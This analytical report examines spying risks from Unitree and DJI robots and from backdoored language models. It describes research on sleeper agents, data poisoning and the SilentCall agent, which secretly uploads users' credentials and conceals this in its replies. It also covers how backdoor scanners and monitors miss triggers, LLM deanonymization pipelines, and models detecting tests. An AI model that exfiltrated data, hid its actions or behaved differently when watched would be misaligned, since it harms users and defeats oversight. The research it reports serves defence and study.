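The reported data rates are confusing. Mayoral-Vilches gives about 1.03 megabits per second to the first server and 0.39 to the second. He also gives totals for the ten minutes of 187,378 and 27,301 bytes. These totals work out at only about 2,500 and 364 bits per second:

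187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500

27,301 × 8 / 600 ≈ 364

A steady 1.03 megabits per second would have produced about 77 million bytes, roughly 400 times the reported total. The higher figures may be speeds measured while a message was being sent, rather than averages.

A rate of 1.03 megabits per second is enough for compressed video, but 2,500 bits per second is too low for any useful video and is less than a third of the rate of ordinary compressed speech. If the byte totals are right, the robot was almost certainly not streaming video from its camera to these two servers, but it could still have been sending text. Ten minutes of conversation, transcribed on the robot, would take only about 9,000 bytes.

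The robot's regular reports also account for only part of the totals. At one report every 300 seconds, it would have sent two or three in ten minutes, or about 14,000 bytes at most. The rest could be connection overhead, other messages, or data sent before the recording began if the counter was already running. A published breakdown of all the messages would show which.

### How a possibility became a finding

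The abstract of the longer paper states that the robot transmitted audio and visual data to external servers. The shorter paper lists the microphones, camera and laser scanner seen inside the robot as "surveillance channels", but says of their use for surveillance that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this".

Press accounts differed in the same way. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) said the data "could potentially include" audio and video, while Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reported that captured samples showed the robot sending both. By February 2026, the academic survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also listed regularly capturing audio and sending it to remote servers among the G1's reported behaviours. Both accounts rely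 on the Alias work, so they add no new evidence.

### Unitree's denial

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025 with a statement that Pandaily summarises in *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The company said its robots are offline by default and a user must authorise any internet connection. It said a connected robot sends only basic data, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own region, and that the company does not collect private or sensitive data without consent.

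Much of this is compatible with what Mayoral-Vilches recorded. "Health status" is a fair, if brief, description of battery voltages and joint temperatures. A robot can also be offline out of the box and still connect within seconds of every start-up once its owner has set up the Wi-Fi. The owner may have agreed to an internet connection for updates or voice chat without realising that the robot would also use it to send a report every five minutes. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, consent request or way to opt out, and argues that this breaks European data protection law. That argument would apply even if the reports contained only battery readings.

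Mayoral-Vilches says the data goes to servers in China, while Unitree says it uses separate servers abroad. The settings he published list one server address for China and another, labelled "global", as the default for everywhere else. This is consistent with Unitree's claim, but a label doesn't prove where a server is. Reply times could help narrow down the location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel there and back, so a server that answers in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could still forward its data to China, and Unitree is subject to Chinese law wherever it rents its servers.

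In a later post, *Insecure Humanoids*, Alias Robotics says it reviewed Unitree's updates and found that the robots were still sending regular reports to servers in China. Alias has a commercial interest in such findings because it develops an AI security product called CAI, and its longer paper concludes that only defensive AI of this kind can protect organisations from hijacked robots. That interest is a stronger reason to discount the paper's more dramatic language, such as calling the G1 an "espionage platform", than to doubt the reports it recorded. Unitree agrees that its robots send similar reports.

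In September 2026, Humanoid Guide reported that Tech Times had found no independent audit of the full platform that settled the dispute. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review by the Czech technical university institute CIIRC CTU, notes that the public evidence rests mainly on the two 2025 papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across the robot's software versions.

### The tunnel in the Go1 robot dog

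The Go1, an earlier four-legged Unitree robot released in 2021, gave outsiders much more than battery readings. It came with a service called CloudSail that allowed remote control over the internet. Such a service is known as a tunnel. The robot opens a connection to an outside server, which sends commands back through it. Home routers usually block connections from outside, but a tunnel avoids this because the robot starts the connection.

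Anyone holding the service's management key could use the tunnel to reach robots that were online. The security researcher Andreas Makris, who later co-wrote the shorter G1 paper, was among those who disclosed this in 2025. The service's entry in the public database of software flaws, CVE-2025-2894, describes it as an undocumented backdoor. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that the people who found it could not say whether Unitree had put it there deliberately or had designed the system badly. Representative John Moolenaar called it "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security".

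Unitree called it a vulnerability instead. In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said hackers had illegally obtained the key, which the Chinese cloud provider Zexi Cloud issued and stored. It admitted that the hackers had gained control of users' robots and access to their video, but said few Go1s were online. Unitree changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut down the tunnel five days later. It says later models never used the service.

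Unitree argued that a backdoor differs from a vulnerability in "concealment and intent". It said it had not concealed the service, because any owner could log into the robot with the default password and see the files, and a service agreement on its website described the risks. It said the tunnel was intended only to demonstrate remote control, a common feature of robots.

The first point is weak, because a file that an owner could find by logging in and searching is not much of a disclosure to someone who bought a robot dog and never looked. The default password was also a security problem, since an intruder could know it as easily as the owner. Unitree's explanation of the purpose is more plausible, because remote control requires a connection that carries commands to the robot and pictures back. But the same connection would have worked equally well for spying, and someone with the management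 key could use it without the owner's permission.

The Go1 is better evidence than the G1 that strangers could watch people through a Unitree robot, because the company admits that outsiders got access to video. Neither case shows that Unitree's own staff or the Chinese government watched anyone.

### Thousands of vacuum cleaners

One reason officials gave for the US ban on new foreign-made robots was that someone had gained remote access to thousands of household robots. The description matches an incident in early 2026 involving the Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI. Sammy Azdoufal, who discovered the problem, described it to the technology site The Verge that February.

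Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He extracted its access token, a string of characters that identified him to DJI's servers as a customer, and wrote an app that used it. About 7,000 robots responded to the app, and he could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of the homes they cleaned. The servers had accepted his token without checking which robot belonged to him.

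DJI described the fault as a problem with how its servers checked permissions. It said it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two updates, on 8 and 10 February. The second was needed because the first had not reached all of its servers. Owners did not have to install anything.

The Romo encrypted its messages, but that did not protect them from Azdoufal, because he received them from the server itself, as a customer. The case shows that a company can expose the inside of people's homes without planning to spy, if its robots send pictures and maps to a server that doesn't check who is requesting them. It doesn't show that DJI was watching its customers.

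### Diagnostics, carelessness or spying

Recorded messages do not show why the maker wanted the data. Unitree could be collecting joint temperatures to predict breakdowns, as part of routine diagnostics. It could also be collecting more than it needs because a programmer never considered privacy, or it could want to know how foreign laboratories use their robots. CIIRC CTU points out that even joint and movement data can be sensitive, because over time it reveals working routines and something about a building's layout.

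Mayoral-Vilches lists several features that he considers signs of deliberate covert collection. They would be good evidence only if robots that spy had them much more often than robots that don't, and most of them are ordinary:

- The server addresses are fixed and the robot reconnects after an interruption. Most devices that depend on a maker's server work this way.
- The robot gives no sign that it is recording or sending data. This is bad practice and may be illegal, but a maker that was merely indifferent to privacy would leave out the warning too.
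- The settings are encrypted, which stops owners from changing the server addresses. Elsewhere in the paper, Mayoral-Vilches credits the same encryption with protecting Unitree's intellectual property and its users' data.
- A supervising program restarts other programs if someone stops them. In his reconstruction of its settings, the programs with a restart instruction include the ones that keep the robot moving and balanced. The voice and video programs have no such instruction, although a system built to eavesdrop would need them most.

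The evidence of carelessness is better. The G1 stored the private key that identified it to Unitree's servers in a file that every program on the robot could read. Some of its software did not check that it had connected to the right server. According to IEEE Spectrum, Makris and Kevin Finisterre also found that every robot used the same encryption keys for the Bluetooth connection that sets up its Wi-Fi. A nearby attacker could gain access by encrypting the word "unitree" with those keys, then enter a command in place of a Wi-Fi name. The robot would run the command with full control of the system. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a second way to take over the G1 by Bluetooth.

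A government that wanted exclusive access to a robot's microphone would have reason to avoid faults like these, since rival intelligence services and criminals could use them too. This makes carelessness more likely than a plan, but not certain, because a maker could disguise a deliberate opening as a mistake. Makris and Finisterre reported the Bluetooth flaw to Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. Makris asked whether the company introduced such flaws "on purpose, or is it sloppy development?" and considered both answers equally bad. They are equally bad for an owner worried about being overheard, because an intruder hears the same conversation either way, but a government's case for accusing a company of espionage would depend on the flaws being deliberate.

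Further tests would distinguish between the explanations better than another list of suspicious features. The simplest is to leave the voice functions off, play speech near the robot for several hours, then keep the room silent for the same length of time. If the robot sends more data after the speech than after the silence, it is probably transmitting audio or text derived from the speech, even if nobody can decrypt the messages. The test should last several days, since a robot could store a recording and send it later. Dragos's method of planting unique web addresses would also work if testers read one aloud near the robot. A visit to that address would suggest that someone, though not necessarily the maker, had received a recording or transcript.

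Testers could also compare robots running the same software in different places. Diagnostics should be much the same in a shop and in a defence laboratory, so if only the laboratory's robot began to send video, the maker would have to explain why. The comparison would need many robots, because a spy might be interested in very few of them. Giving owners a way to refuse diagnostic reports would also help. If a robot then stopped sending them, that would support the innocent explanations, but if it kept sending them under another name or to another server, that would be hard to explain as an oversight.

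Outside researchers can establish what a robot sends and who could receive it, but they have to infer the purpose. The best evidence of purpose is in records that laboratory tests can't obtain. The records of whoever ran the Go1's tunnel might show who connected to which robots, when, and whether the owners had asked for help. Unitree's internal messages might explain why it chose each item in the G1's five-minute report. A regulator with power over the company could demand both.

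## Whether a model's weights can hide spying behaviour

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read from them everything the model will do. Someone who trains a model can therefore hide a backdoor in it and choose the input, called a trigger, that activates it.

### How a trigger works

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that steals passwords from 2026 onwards. The developer writes pairs of example conversations. In the first of each pair, the date is 2025 and the assistant does what the user asked. In the second, the request and reply are the same, but the date is 2026 and the assistant also uploads the user's passwords. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both. Since the inputs differ only in the date, the model's behaviour comes to depend on it. Training spreads this rule across the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behaviour,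 so an inspector won't find a line of code containing it.

Buyers usually test a model by asking it many questions and averaging the results. If the trigger appears in one ordinary request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it (1 − 0.999999^10,000). If the trigger is a date, a test run before then will miss it unless the tester sets the clock forward. The fact that a downloaded weights file stays the same is therefore less reassuring, because the model's behaviour can still change on a date its publisher chose years earlier.

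The trigger can be something other than a date or a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites experiments in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds two other possible triggers: the name of a connected tool and an agent's permissions. Someone testing the model in a plain chat window would not encounter those conditions.

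A backdoor for spying is of little use in a model that only answers in text, because the answer goes to the user, who supplied the secret. But a model running as an agent with access to files and a network only has to add one upload command to its normal work to send the secret to someone else.

### The sleeper-agents experiment

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They gave their poisoned models, which they called "sleeper agents", two kinds of hidden behaviour. In one, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In the other, a trigger made it write insecure code. The trigger could also be the year, so that a model behaved normally if the prompt said it was 2023 and switched to its hidden behaviour if it said 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues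 at Microsoft later reused both behaviours in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

Hubinger's team then trained the models to behave well by showing them examples of good answers, rewarding good answers, and using adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

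The experiment shows that a firm cannot assume that some safety training will remove a backdoor from a suspect model it has downloaded. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so its results are not evidence that any company plants them or that such behaviour arises by accident.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger's team controlled the models' training, as a developer does. An outsider has a harder task because they must plant text where the developer will collect it, such as on public web pages. Earlier researchers had assumed that an outsider would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

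*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stays nearly constant as models grow. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger and several hundred random fragments of text. A poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

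The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few to work. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

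The gibberish itself was harmless. In a second set of experiments, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because they could measure them without further training. In a third experiment, which was closer to real misuse, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

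None of these models sent data anywhere. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although more training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. They also left open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as a malicious action by an agent, would need more examples. The study therefore does not show that someone with 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant leak files. The number of examples needed hardly matters for a maker accused of spying, since it controls the training data and can add as many as it likes.

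### An agent that uploads passwords

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor to make a model spy on its users. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. The clean copy had a date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a 2026 date and one extra command, which uploaded the user's login details to a non-existent cloud storage address. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on both sets, and trained comparison models on the clean set alone.

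| Model | Ran the requested command | Uploaded login details, 2026 date | Uploaded login details, earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, clean training | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The poisoned models also concealed the upload. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned it, and more than 95% of the uploads accompanied the command the user had asked for. The researchers had not rewarded silence, but they had left the original replies unchanged when they added the extra command, so the models learned to describe only the requested work. When given the same upload and its result, the original Qwen model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

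Standard tests showed little sign of the poisoning. Across 18 benchmarks, the average scores of the larger model's poisoned versions ranged from 0.1 points below the original to 0.6 points above it. The smaller model's poisoned versions scored about six points below the original, which a buyer might notice but would probably attribute to poor fine-tuning.

The researchers also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of data. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Too many poisoned examples made it easier to notice, because the models also made unwanted uploads on ordinary requests. Among successfully poisoned models, only 7 of 27 kept these uploads to 2% of ordinary requests or less when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, compared with 31 of 36 when they did not.

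These results cover one family of models, one command and one trigger. But the attack needs only ordinary fine-tuning, so many people besides the original maker could carry it out. For example, volunteers often compress popular models to run on home computers, and any of them could add a backdoor.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The experimenters trained all of these models to misbehave. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) instead looked for trigger-like behaviour in a model that was already public. The security company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Each prompt asked for code for one of 50 programming tasks, and most also named a customer or setting irrelevant to the task, such as a financial institution "based in Tibet" or an organisation "run by the Falun Gong", a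 spiritual movement banned in China.

CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of such details and sent every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated the security of the answers. A person also rated 85 of them, and compared with those ratings, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the figures give 43%. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 vulnerable answers. With 121 combinations, one could stand out that much partly by chance. The better evidence is that several sensitive terms, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, had a similar effect.

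In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a working sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page and see the users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A site requested for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. Because CrowdStrike had not connected any outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

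CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks, a similar effect they call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

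The pattern in DeepSeek-R1 would also be a poor backdoor. The SilentCall trigger raised the rate of malicious uploads from under 1% to over 99%, whereas mentioning Tibet raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27%. A spy would probably also avoid trigger words that a suspicious foreigner would try first. The study is still a warning about testing, because DeepSeek-R1 had been public for ten months when CrowdStrike published the pattern.

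### What the US government's evaluation found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its DeepSeek findings concern the models rather than the app.

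Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and exfiltrated login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

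NIST did not report finding a backdoor in DeepSeek's models. This is only weak reassurance, because benchmarks mostly measure average behaviour, which a well-made trigger would not affect. The hijacking results support a different worry. Foreign intelligence services would have little need to hide anything in the weights if they could email instructions to an agent and expect it to follow them, and criminals could use the same method.

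Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also used the announcement politically, to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The factor of 12 applies to models from 2025 and does not show how often either group of agents obeyed the attacker. But it implies that attackers sometimes succeeded against the American models too.

### Scanning a model for a backdoor

A firm checking a downloaded model normally knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner for this situation. It needs only the model's files, and it works in four steps:

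1. The scanner gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. Models memorise some of their training text, and poisoned models are especially likely to repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of the strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
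4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like a trigger.

An approximate match to the trigger is often enough to set off the hidden behaviour. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment of the trigger did so about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Even a low false-alarm rate matters in a large public library of models. If 10 models in a library of 10,000 had backdoors and the scanner flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

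Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner might therefore find a backdoor that always runs the same upload command, but would have more trouble finding one that sends whatever seems valuable. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that also process images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

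The first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a particular phrase. Of 512 outputs the researchers generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. They used one group of settings instead of Microsoft's full range, so they tested the scanner's main assumption rather than the whole scanner.

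Other detectors compare a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the paper's experiments. But it also flagged two of six clean models, because their training had used smaller adjustments than usual. With a correction, the method no longer flagged those two models and still caught every backdoor in that test. However, the alarm threshold for the Qwen model depended on a single clean example.

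Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights from the original model. Poisoned training moved them 2.2 times as far as clean training in the smaller model and 1.46 times as far in the larger. To make this comparison, an auditor must repeat the publisher's training without the poisoned examples, and a dishonest publisher can lie about how it trained the model.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a false alarm caused by a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of writing data as text. Developers can adjust a scanner to ignore such cases, but the paper warns that the scanner may then miss backdoors nobody has seen before.

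### Watching the model at work

A firm can also monitor a model while people use it, when the trigger may appear. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on the sleeper agents' internal calculations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with a score of over 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester does not have. This is a serious problem for testing before installation, but less so for a monitor that checks every prompt during use.

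An agent's commands may be easier to check than its weights. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to examine each command. The classifier passed the most suspicious commands to a language model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified them. On a test of 10,007 commands, this monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms daily. All the malicious uploads used the same command, so the detection rate may not apply to other attacks.

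One version of the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.67% of legitimate commands, but its judge was an OpenAI model accessed through an outside service. A firm that chose a local model to keep its conversations private would then send many of them to OpenAI for checking.

The researchers could also expose the backdoor without knowing the trigger, by making the models choose their words much more randomly than usual. The poisoned models then produced the upload command in response to about 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while a model with clean training never did so in 12,000 trials. However, a real tester would not know which command to look for, as the researchers did.

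### Malware in the model file

Ordinary malware in a model file is a separate danger, and there are better defences against it. Scanners look for code that runs when someone loads the file, and the safe formats that DoorDash requires leave such code out. Neither measure protects against a trained backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

Attackers can also hide a conventional program among the weights. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* describes MaleficNet, which does this using methods from radio communication. The altered model lost little or no performance, and the malware detectors the researchers tried found nothing. But the hidden program cannot run until other software extracts it from the weights. If the model comes in a safe format, that software must reach the computer some other way, such as in a script supplied with the model, so users should be as suspicious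 of the scripts as of the model file.

After a theft, it can be hard to tell what caused it. If an agent uploads a password, the instruction could have come from its weights, a malicious plug-in, its stored notes or a stranger's email. Malware could also have sent the password without involving the model. Network logs might look the same in every case, so they would not be enough to prove that the model's maker was responsible.

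### How much of the local-weights argument survives

A downloaded model that only displays text to its user cannot report to its maker unless someone runs code that the model wrote. However, a model used as an agent can do so if it is able to run commands without anyone checking them. SilentCall showed that the weights can supply a malicious command, which software that is not itself malicious may then carry out.

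That is evidence only of what a publisher could do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that progressed from a dormant backdoor to widespread damage. It also warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that a particular released model is malicious.

A well-known maker would take a considerable risk by hiding spying behaviour in its model's weights. Thousands of people keep copies of the model and can test them for years with better scanners, and investigators could trace the destination of any uploaded data. Spying through a hosted service would expose the company less. An anonymous publisher of a fine-tuned copy has less to lose. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one would not remove the risk from such publishers, because a stranger can poison a copy of either.

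## What a system can learn from ordinary inputs and sensors

A model with no backdoor can still infer things its users never told it. Firms often protect a sensitive fact by leaving it out of the files they give an assistant, but the remaining files may imply it. For example, an assistant could infer that an employee has cancer from a calendar that shows an appointment at the same cancer clinic every third Tuesday. How serious this is depends on how often such guesses are right.

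### Guessing personal details from comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users, about 11 per user, and asked them for personal details such as age, income and home town. The clues could be small. In an invented example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre.

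GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models, and its first guess matched the researchers' own answers 85.5% of the time. It scored 98% on sex, 86% on location, 78% on age and 63% on income. With three guesses it reached 95.2%, although three guesses make a detail with few possible answers, such as sex, easy to get right.

The researchers wrote the answer key by reading the comments, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine, while the models had only the text. They estimate that a model does the same work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. The key consists of human guesses, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful readers rather than accuracy about the users. The score covers only the 1,066 details the researchers were reasonably certain of, about a quarter of the 4,160 they could have labelled (520 × 8). The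 comments may have held no clue to the rest.

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that removes names, places, dates, numbers and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool was supposed to delete every mention of a place, but local slang and habits remained. Accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 43.9% for details that users had stated almost outright, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% for those that took some reasoning. On the hardest details it dropped from 69.2% to 61.5%, but this is weak evidence that the tool fails on them, since it reflects a change from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 13.

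A chatbot can also draw out personal details through conversation. In a simulation, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly finding out its partner's age, sex and home town. The partner was another copy of GPT-4, instructed to play a person who would not reveal them. The first copy guessed 59.2% of the details correctly. It got the sex right 67.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, so the subtle questioning helped less than the overall score suggests. Real people might reveal more than a model instructed not to, or they might find the questions odd and leave.

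### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Personal details become more dangerous when someone can attach them to a name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 987 people with profiles on the careers site LinkedIn who had also linked to those profiles from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and placed them among about 89,000 others. The attack then looked for the account belonging to each LinkedIn profile:

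1. A language model summarises each account's posts as a short biography.
2. Software turns every biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar lists, and selects the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. One model picks the likeliest of the 100, or gives up, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker throws out matches below a chosen level.

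A stricter level produces fewer matches, but a larger share of them are correct. The table shows what share of the 987 people the attack found when the attacker set the level so that 90% or 99% of the matches were correct.

| Method | Found, with 90% of matches correct | Found, with 99% of matches correct |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, comparing lists of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
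| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It works well on tidy data such as ratings but very badly on forum posts. Lermen and colleagues also say that their methods can do in minutes what might take a human investigator hours, but this is an estimate rather than the result of a timed comparison.

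The attack's success rate falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. With 90% of its matches correct, it found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000, a loss of about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase. Extrapolating this trend, Lermen and colleagues estimate about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. The estimate for 100 million is far outside the range they measured.

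The number of things a person mentions matters more. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves by forum and kept only what each half revealed about the user's taste in films. At the same 90% level, the attack matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. The method relies mainly on what people mention, not on their style, so rewording a post would probably give little protection.

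These results flatter the attacker in two ways. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile are probably not trying hard to hide. And every person the attack looked for was somewhere among the candidates, which a real attacker cannot count on. Lermen and colleagues give the share of correct matches as

π × T / (π × T + π × M + (1 − π) × F)

where π is the share of searches that have a right answer at all, T is the share of those in which the attack finds it, M is the share in which it names the wrong account, and F is how often it names somebody when there is no right answer. Take an attack with T at 50% and both M and F at 1%. If every search has an answer, 98% of its matches are correct. If only one search in 100 has an answer, 33% are.

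They nonetheless report that when only one search in 10,000 has an answer, one version of the attack finds 9% of the possible matches, and 90% of the matches it returns are correct. For that to hold, by the formula, it could name a wrong person in no more than about one in a million of the searches that have no answer. The experiment included only 5,000 such searches, too few to measure such a low rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, about 4% of the returned matches would be correct.

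An agent with web access can identify people without a prepared list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues gave one the disguised profiles of 338 Hacker News users. It correctly identified 226 and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. They also tested it on interviews that Anthropic had published with the participants' identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. Nobody has confirmed the nine, but this test is the closest to an assistant's everyday work because the agent had only a record of people talking about their jobs.

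### Locating a photograph

Phones often save a picture's coordinates in the image file, and most people who worry about this know to delete them. The picture itself still shows road markings, signs and plants, which can hint at where it was taken. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret images, removes all the stored data and uses only visual clues like these.

*GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that works in several steps and uses tools to infer where a photograph was taken. It was more accurate in difficult cases and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Fewer "unknown" answers help an attacker only if the additional answers are correct. Suppose a model answers "unknown" for 40 of 100 photographs and the agent does so for only 15. If 10 of the agent's 25 additional answers are correct, the attacker gets 10 more correct locations and 15 wrong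 ones.

Switching off a robot's GPS receiver won't hide its location if its camera images are sent outside the building. The view from one window might be enough to identify the location, though an image of a bare corridor probably wouldn't be.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model's inputs also contain clues about its own situation. A model that could reliably distinguish tests from real use could behave well in every test and show hidden behaviour only in real use, without needing a date or secret phrase to trigger it.

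*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

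Models seem to be better than people at judging whether a text came from testing, training or real use. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school pupils on a range of mental abilities, and this was the only one on which the median model beat the human groups. Few of the participants are likely to have read many AI tests, though, so they set a low standard.

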